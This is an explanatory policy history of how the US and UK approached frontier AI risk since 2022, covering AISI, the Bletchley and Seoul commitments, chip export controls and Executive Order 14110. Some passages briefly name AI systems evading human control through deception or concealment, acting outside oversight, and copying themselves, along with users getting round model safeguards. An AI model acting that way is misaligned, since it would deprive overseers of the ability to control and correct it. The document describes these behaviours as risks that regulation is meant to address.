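# US and UK policy on systemic risk from frontier AI models since 2022

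## How did the US and UK regulate AI before 2023, and why do frontier models fit that system badly?

Frontier AI policy is the set of rules, agreements and government tests aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, rather than at particular products that contain AI. Until late 2022, the United States and the United Kingdom left AI to their existing regulators, so a medicines agency dealt with AI in medical devices and a financial regulator dealt with AI in lending. Since then, both governments have set up institutes to test models, obtained voluntary commitments from developers and drafted laws. The US has also used reporting rules and export controls, and has revoked some of its measures. The older system remains in place, and most arguments about the newer measures concern what that system could not cover.

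### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one a few years later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) closely follows the UK government's wording and defines frontier models as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. "Foundation model" is a broader term for any model that a developer trains on a vast quantity of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind of foundation model.

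Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have often used training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), reports that only a handful of models had passed the threshold when EU lawmakers proposed it. It also cites an estimate that the compute used to train the most capable models was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set level with the frontier would equal one sixteenth of the frontier's compute two years later, so any fixed number needs revising.

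Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's own capabilities or wide use and so crosses sectors. The usual examples are large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and nobody can reliably stop it. The EU's AI Act legally defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

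American and British officials seldom use the term "systemic risk" and more often speak of national security, or of severe or catastrophic risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on an executive order of June 2026, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The choice of words probably matters, because "national security" suggests hackers and weapons and gives security agencies a claim to the subject, while the EU's definition of systemic risk also includes damage to rights and to society at large.

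Sector-specific regulation, finally, is the regulation of AI by existing bodies, each covering uses in its own field.

### The United States: guidance to agencies

The American baseline dates from 11 February 2019, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Most of it concerns research money, government data and the training of workers. In section 6, on regulation, he gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and draft rules, 180 days to write guidance on how agencies should approach AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to reply with plans.

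An executive order is an instruction from the president that binds executive agencies. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) describes the 2019 order as carrying the force of law. But a president cannot use an order to give agencies powers Congress has withheld or to spend money Congress has not appropriated. Section 10 of the 2019 order acknowledges these limits and adds that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. An order can reach private companies only where a statute already lets the president or an agency direct them. A later president can also easily revoke an order by issuing another. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which put reporting duties on frontier developers, lasted until his successor revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15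 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

OMB issued the guidance in November 2020, some fifteen months late. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Russell Vought (2020), then the office's director, set a presumption against new rules. He told agencies to consider regulating only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard". He also told them to compare the risk of an AI system with the risk of whatever it would replace, so a system that made fewer errors than the current method should presumably go ahead even though it still made some.

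Vought's ten principles include scientific integrity, fairness, disclosure, and safety and security. If an agency found that existing rules were sufficient or that new ones were not worth their cost, he suggested sector-specific guidance, pilot programmes with waivers, or voluntary standards. He also reminded agencies that they might in some cases use their authority against burdensome and inconsistent state laws. This was an early form of the argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

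All of this concerned "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks within one domain. This limit suited a memo about applications, but it was already becoming outdated, because OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a short written prompt, that May. In a technical appendix, Vought warned that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from what people originally intended. He advised that existing approaches to risk remained relevant, though some kinds of AI might strain them.

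By late 2022, most of the agencies that probably owed a plan under the memo had not submitted one. The Department of Energy's public reply, *M-21-06* (2021), amounts to one sentence stating that the department "has no information in response". Even this light-touch system had mostly not been put into practice, and the plans available in 2022 did not show which federal body would deal with a dangerous general-purpose model.

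The Biden administration approached AI as a civil rights issue. On 4 October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists the Blueprint's five principles as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human to turn to when a system fails. Under its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022). That scope fits a program that screens job applicants but is a poor fit for a chatbot that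 helps somebody make a pathogen.

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework. This voluntary guide for any organisation divides work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, and NIST cannot make anyone follow it.

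One binding trade measure from this period did affect frontier models. In October 2022, the US restricted China's access to the most advanced computing chips, which Ritchie and colleagues describe as fundamental to scaling up AI models. The restriction affected who could train large models abroad but required nothing of American developers training them at home.

### The United Kingdom: principles for regulators

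British ministers reached a similar position and stated it more explicitly. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to "make Britain a global AI superpower" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2023). It kept the government's view, held since 2018, that existing regulators should govern AI at the point of use. Ministers also promised to review two alternatives, removing some existing rules and writing new ones across all sectors, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Near its end, the strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks, but the main regulatory concerns were bias, opacity and jobs.

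In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport conceded that the UK had no law written explicitly to regulate AI, only a patchwork of requirements made for other purposes. It also said that businesses could not tell which laws applied to them, and that regulators' remits overlapped and their powers differed. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could fine offenders, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not. The department also identified gaps, including weak incentives for developers to put safety first.

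The proposed solution was six principles that every regulator would interpret for its own field. Regulators were to start with guidance or voluntary measures, and to focus on high risks supported by clear evidence rather than "hypothetical" ones. That focus is sensible for a body that inspects hospitals, but applying it across the whole system left nobody responsible for preparing for harms that had not yet occurred.

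In March 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the UK government published the promised white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper is a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament, often with legislation in mind, but it does not itself change the law. This one merged two of the six principles, leaving five. First, AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Second, people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its decisions. Third, systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights. Fourth, there should be clear lines of responsibility for what a system does. Fifth, people harmed by a system should have a way to challenge the outcome.

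Regulators would apply the principles without any new statute, and therefore only within their existing powers. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. They expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to require regulators to have due regard to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. A central government team would watch for risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

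The white paper identified a gap in the regulation of foundation models but did not fill it. The government accepted that LLMs were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that this made them hard to govern. It suggested a statutory duty to report models above a certain size, reasoning that compute is much easier to assess and govern than data or talent. Yet it held that specific regulatory action was "premature" and risked stifling innovation. It had a real reason to wait, because researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed, and a law drafted then could easily have targeted the wrong thing. Seven months later, the US adopted a reporting duty roughly like the one the UK had suggested.

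Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, was quick to criticise the approach. In a speech that Ritchie and colleagues quote, he predicted "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and a complete failure to regulate development where no regulator existed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, was less critical. Its response to the government's consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules from sector-specific applications.

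Different rules would need an Act of Parliament. A British government announces the laws it intends to pass in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a parliamentary session. The speech has political weight but no legal effect. Ministers may introduce a promised bill late or never, and it becomes law only after Parliament passes it and it receives royal assent. In the July 2024 speech, a new Labour government said it would seek to establish legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. No such law existed a year later, when Ritchie and colleagues finished their history.

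### One model, three users

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A hospital uses a tool built on the model to read patients' records and suggest diagnoses. A bank uses the same model to help decide who gets a loan. A criminal uses it to look for flaws in a company's network and write code that exploits them. The authorities in place at the start of 2023 applied to this case roughly as follows.

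| Activity | UK | US | What the authority could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in a hospital | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Food and Drug Administration | Whether the tool is safe and works for its medical purpose |
| Lending by a bank | Financial Conduct Authority; Information Commissioner's Office | Federal bank regulators; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The bank's controls, and its treatment of customers and their data |
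| Attack on a network | Police and prosecutors, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 | FBI and Justice Department, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The attacker's conduct, usually after the event |
| Training and release of the model | No body with a remit over dangerous capabilities | No body with a remit over dangerous capabilities | |

The system handled the hospital's case best. Medical device law covers software with a medical purpose, and in 2022 the MHRA published a roadmap for clarifying what that meant for AI. The bank had more rules to satisfy, and they were less clear. The UK government used the example of a fictional insurer that sets its prices with AI. It said data protection, equality, consumer protection and financial services law could all be relevant, and admitted that such a firm would struggle to work out which applied. Still, in both cases an organisation has a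 legal duty, and a regulator that knows the field has something it can forbid.

An attacker has no licence for a regulator to revoke. Criminal law can punish attackers and may deter them, but it is hard to enforce against someone working anonymously from another country, and the damage is usually done before any prosecution.

The gap in the last row exists because Parliament and Congress define a regulator's remit by a kind of product, firm or transaction, and a general-purpose model is none of these until somebody puts it to use. The MHRA can keep an unsafe diagnostic tool off the market, but neither it nor a bank regulator can ask the developer how good the underlying model is at breaking into networks, since that has nothing to do with the tool's medical purpose or with banking. Each regulator supervises a customer of the developer and sees only the model behaviour that its own sector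 uses.

The row needs one qualification, because UK data protection law covers the use of personal data to develop and train AI, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport pointed out. The Information Commissioner therefore had some authority over training itself. But the law protects the people whose data are used, and doesn't address whether the finished model can help design a weapon.

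The British government's 2022 policy paper includes a similar case study, about a start-up that builds a customer-service platform on an LLM and hopes to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Officials treated the start-up's problem as uncertainty about the cost of compliance, which coordinated guidance from several regulators would reduce. The case study leaves out the company that trained the LLM, which shows that officials were focused on the businesses using these models. The omission was understandable in July 2022, because the models they named as examples, such as GPT-3, were not obviously dangerous.

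### Regulating the use or the model

Governments can regulate the people who use AI for some purpose or those who develop the model. The British papers make a good case for regulating use, because risk depends heavily on context. A chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop and one that helps with medical diagnosis may run on the same technology, but it would make little sense to regulate them alike. The UK government argued that even "critical infrastructure" is too broad a category, because AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless wherever the machinery is. Regulators who know a field can judge these differences. They can also consider the benefits lost by not using AI, which a body charged only with preventing AI harm would be tempted to ignore. And a rule about outcomes stays current when the technology changes, unlike a legal definition of a "large"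 model.

Placing duties on developers also has a drawback. According to the white paper, innovation could suffer if developers had to answer for everything third parties might do with their models. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, partly support this concern but draw a different conclusion. They write that the engineers behind a language model "cannot possibly anticipate and test for" all the ways people could use it. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer with an interest in the answer.) But they add that users who had no part in designing a system may be too far removed from it to foresee how it could go wrong. This weakens the case for regulating use alone, since the hospital, which knows medicine, and the developer, which knows the model, may both miss a failure that arises from combining the two.

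The case for regulating models starts with the fact that a defect in a foundation model can quickly affect every product built on it, as the British government recognised. One correction by the developer may therefore do more than many by its customers. The developer can also act before release, but no sector regulator can require it to. Acting before release matters most for open models, because a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, and anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards.

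Advocates add that such rules could be narrow. Ritchie and colleagues explain that because the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, governments could regulate only a handful of the riskiest and leave most AI companies alone. They are sympathetic to the idea, which the second author, Markus Anderljung, helped to develop, but they also list objections. Some critics feared that frontier rules would centralise power. Others thought the focus on national security was speculative and distracted from harms already under way. There was also no agreement on a definition of the frontier that would still work once better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. One can add that tests of a model's capabilities cannot establish how people will use them. A test may show that a model can explain how a virus spreads, but the same explanation could help a vaccine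 researcher or a terrorist.

Governments can regulate both the uses of AI and the developers of the underlying models. A diagnostic tool still needs a medical regulator, whatever duties the model's developer may have. The EU's AI Act does both. As Schuett and colleagues summarise it, the Act regulates many uses by risk and requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

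The main disagreement is over harms caused by people no regulator supervises, such as attackers, or by no person at all, as in loss of control. For these harms, regulating how AI is used adds little to the criminal law. In 2022 and 2023, British defenders of that approach argued, in effect, that such harms were still hypothetical and that government understood the technology too poorly to write good rules for it. Given the evidence, these claims were reasonable when ministers made them, but a more capable model, or a government able to test one, could make them untrue.

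## What did the UK government do about frontier models in 2023 and 2024?

In March 2023, British ministers said it was too early to regulate foundation models. Over the next fourteen months, they funded a research team, turned it into a permanent testing institute, hosted one international summit and co-hosted another, and obtained written safety promises from most of the leading developers. They passed no law on frontier models, so a developer could have ignored all of these measures without breaching any new legal duty.

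| Date | Measure | Kind | What it asked of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Money | Nothing |
| June 2023 | Early or priority access to models for the Taskforce | Promise by companies | Access, with no legal force |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Institution | Cooperation with tests, by consent |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Promise by governments | Openness about safety plans, as encouragement only |
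| November 2023 | Agreement on safety testing | Promise by governments and companies | Support for outside tests, with no legal force |
| February 2024 | Response to the white paper consultation | Policy statement, with money for regulators | Nothing yet |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul | Promise by companies | A published safety framework, with no legal force |

### From the Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute

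Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the Taskforce, which would report directly to them, on 24 April 2023. It was modelled on the body that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about economic growth. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability in foundation models and wide adoption of them. The Taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The press release mentions safety often, but largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would use the technology.

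The emphasis changed in June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Hogarth had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and had argued in print that the race towards artificial general intelligence could be slowed. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the coming months, ahead of an international summit. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

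On 7 September, ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The taskforce's work still included strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

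Ministers split these tasks when they converted the Taskforce into AISI on 2 November 2023. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute safety research and model evaluations, and left the work on national capability and public-sector adoption with Donelan's department. The Taskforce, which ministers had announced just over six months earlier mainly to promote adoption, thus lost that part of its remit. The government also promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Because this promise did not require a new statute, later ministers could withdraw it without passing one.

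In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) gave the reasons for having a state body. Companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and some tests required very sensitive national security knowledge and could expose private testers to legal trouble. She added that the institute was not a regulator. It would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not certify any model as safe. It depended on developers for access, and the founding paper says only that ministers "will seek" to extend to the institute the access that companies had promised the Taskforce. Its staff could raise a dangerous capability with the developer and the rest of government, but they could not order a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch.

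### Sunak's case against rushing

Sunak had announced the institute a week earlier, at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. But he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he favoured innovation by default and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He argued that the government should first learn to test the models itself.

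The second reason is stronger, but it counts less against some laws than others. A government that does not understand a technology can learn about it by requiring developers to report large training runs or submit models for testing. President Biden ordered such reports in the US four days after Sunak spoke.

Sunak's plan would still let developers decide whether anyone else could test their models, which is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the companies. He pointed out that only the developers were testing their models, that they did not always understand what those models might become able to do, and that they had incentives to compete on speed. He concluded that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

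### The Bletchley summit

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended, although some Conservative MPs had opposed inviting it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories saw the main dangers of frontier models as coming from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control when a system does not follow human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation, and they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness,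 but as issues for AI in general.

The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ by country. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration set no timetable and had no means of enforcement. Its value was diplomatic, because the US and China had both signed the same description of the problem.

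On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, a smaller group met to discuss testing. It included ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China was not in the group. The UK government published two accounts of the result, one more strongly worded than the other. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. *Safety Testing* (2023), which is more detailed, says they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and that governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) describes the agreement as non-binding.

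The detailed version also gave governments a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place for models developed in their own countries. This was awkward for Britain because most of the companies present were American. The text preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but it did not give AISI the right to test an American model before release, so AISI would have to rely on the goodwill of the developer and perhaps of the US government.

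Before the summit, Donelan wrote to seven developers asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Her department also published a guide to nine safety practices, such as evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights from theft.

The summit led to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which the British government commissioned Bengio to lead. Sunak was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Bengio's group would likewise summarise existing research, with advice from a panel representing the countries at the summit, and would make no policy recommendations. AISI provided the report's secretariat, and a first version came out at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

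Participants at Bletchley also discussed much stronger measures. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments should presume some models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, or should begin testing during training. They left all of these ideas to later summits.

### Binding rules, but later

On 6 February 2024, the UK government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. In it, ministers conceded more than they had before, accepting that developers of highly capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities and were least covered by existing regulation, while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

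Officials illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool is built on a foreign company's foundation model and discriminates against job applicants. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, and in limited cases the supplier may be too. It would be difficult to hold the foundation model's developer responsible, even if that company was best placed to prevent the fault.

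Ministers therefore expected that every country would "in time" want binding rules for such developers. They suggested setting thresholds that combined training compute with capability tests and changed as the technology advanced. Developers above the thresholds might have duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance. Ministers also admitted that voluntary measures had limits, because companies were competing intensely and their commercial incentives might not match the public good.

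Ministers then set conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate and existing legal powers insufficient. The government would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, and to have found targeted rules that would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but together they are hard to meet. Ministers set no date for deciding whether they had been met, and named no body outside government to decide.

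The sector approach stayed in place for most AI. Ministers gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked several of them to publish their AI plans by the end of April. Ministers also promised an update on new duties for frontier developers by the end of 2024, but lost office in July. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that delay had drawbacks too, because harms would go unaddressed, other countries might set the terms of regulation, and uncertainty could itself hurt British businesses.

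In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had not yet given AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that his company did give the institute access for testing, and that its staff worked as fast as a start-up. Politico's report was early evidence on whether companies would keep their promises, which was directly relevant to one of the government's conditions for legislating. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

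### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration supporting cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, this time without China. The more important result for developers was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made on the first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all sixteen, including the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

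Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly specific about the contents:

- The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took adequate precautions, and must explain how it chose them.
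- It must assess its models against those thresholds, including before release, and monitor how close they are to crossing one.
- It must describe the precautions it will use to stay below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
- It must state what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no precautions can reduce the risk enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

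The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on how they carried it out. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still expected to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The last item in the list is a serious promise, but each company sets its own thresholds, and governments may advise "as appropriate". A developer could therefore keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that its models would never reach it, although it would have to defend that choice in public.

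The commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks them, and no outside body is responsible for ruling on breaches. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The commitments create no liability themselves, though other laws might apply if a company misled its customers or investors. The practical sanction is bad publicity, which works only if outsiders can tell what a company has done. Bengio welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to follow.

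The Seoul commitments led more companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also includes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver, G42, Cohere and xAI. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had compared the frameworks of twelve developers, and lawmakers were using such documents as a point of reference. Later legislation could therefore build on the commitments, though they were not law themselves.

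### Labour's reply

The opposition Labour Party had argued since Bletchley that Sunak was doing too little at home. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" who had warned of grave national security risks and then declined to act on them. AJ Bell's *UK Labour party vows to force firms developing AI to meet requirements* reported Kyle as saying that the US and EU had left Sunak behind. The criticism was fair on binding rules, since the US had just imposed reporting requirements on developers and the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but less fair on testing, where Britain was spending much more than either.

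On the day the summit closed, Labour, then in opposition, promised to make companies report before they trained models above a set level of capability, and to require safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). In February 2024 it proposed making the Bletchley testing agreement legally binding, so that companies would have to share their test data, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*.

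Kyle repeated the plan at London Tech Week in June, three weeks before the general election, and said he would also put AISI on a statutory footing. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying the aim was to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code", which Labour did not seek to disrupt. The two parties therefore disagreed more about whether the law should already require frontier developers to meet standards than about what those developers should do.

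## What did the US government require of frontier developers in 2023 and 2024?

The Biden administration required developers to report on their largest models, but no federal measure in this period required them to meet a safety standard, pass a test or delay a release. Reporting was the only new legal duty for American companies building and releasing models at home. Unlike British ministers, who could only make requests of frontier developers, American officials could also use older statutes that let the president restrict exports and demand information from companies for national defence. The administration used these powers to impose the reporting duty and to control exports of advanced chips and, in its final week, some models.

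### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the first of these measures, which limited China's access to advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using such systems to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The agency was worried about who would have advanced AI and showed little concern about the safety of the AI itself.

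The controls covered only chips that met two conditions, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. A chip had to perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition existed because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. A fast chip for a games console works alone, so companies could still sell it to China.

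Anyone exporting a covered chip to China needed a licence, and officials would presume denial. The requirement also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American software or technology. CSIS calls the result effectively a ban. In 2015, the Obama administration had barred Intel from selling its best chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. In 2022 the government therefore stopped trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones.

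Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, just below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 to close the gap. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, commented the same day that officials were trying to cut China off from leading chips without unduly constraining American businesses. But officials now consider licences for some advanced chips to China case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

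These controls imposed no requirements on American companies training models in the United States. But they established that the government could regulate AI through hardware, which is easier to count than software, and could use a numerical threshold to define who was covered. The rules for models later used both approaches.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), including to test their systems before release. Independent experts would do some of this testing, which would pay attention to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another,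 protect unreleased model weights from hackers and their own staff, and help outsiders find and report flaws.

The other four promises were about public trust. The companies would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. They would prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

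An outsider could check some of these promises, such as the one to publish reports. Others, such as "prioritising" research, are so vague that no company could clearly break them. The companies also did not say what they would do if a test found something dangerous, an omission that the Seoul commitments addressed ten months later.

In September, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Few of them were building frontier models. Nvidia mainly sold chips, and Scale AI sold training data.

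Officials presented the promises as temporary. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), records that the companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In CNAS (2023), the researcher Michael Depp complained that the administration had so far produced mostly non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take an act of Congress. He was right about most kinds of regulation, but the president could impose one requirement without Congress.

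### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the official text is in the Federal Register (2023). Its provisions on frontier models are short. Most of its sections are instructions to agencies on other matters, such as civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

They begin with a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is one that a developer trains on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it works across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples:

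- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching these capabilities. This is sensible because users find ways round safeguards. The parameter count is a weaker part of the definition, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it for longer.

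A developer may not know whether a model meets the last condition until it has trained and tested it, yet the government wanted to hear about models in advance. So the order applied the reporting duties to "potential" dual-use foundation models and told the Commerce Department to define that group in technical terms. Until the department did so, three numbers would serve:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
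- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and fast links between its machines.

The compute threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one, because a specialised model can become good at biology with far less compute than a chatbot needs. However, a model trained mainly on DNA hardly meets the definition's requirement of training on "broad data".

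Companies developing a covered model had to report their current and planned training, how they protected that process from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. NIST, the standards body, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on a model's ability to help people acquire biological weapons, to find and exploit software flaws, to influence real or virtual events, and to copy itself.

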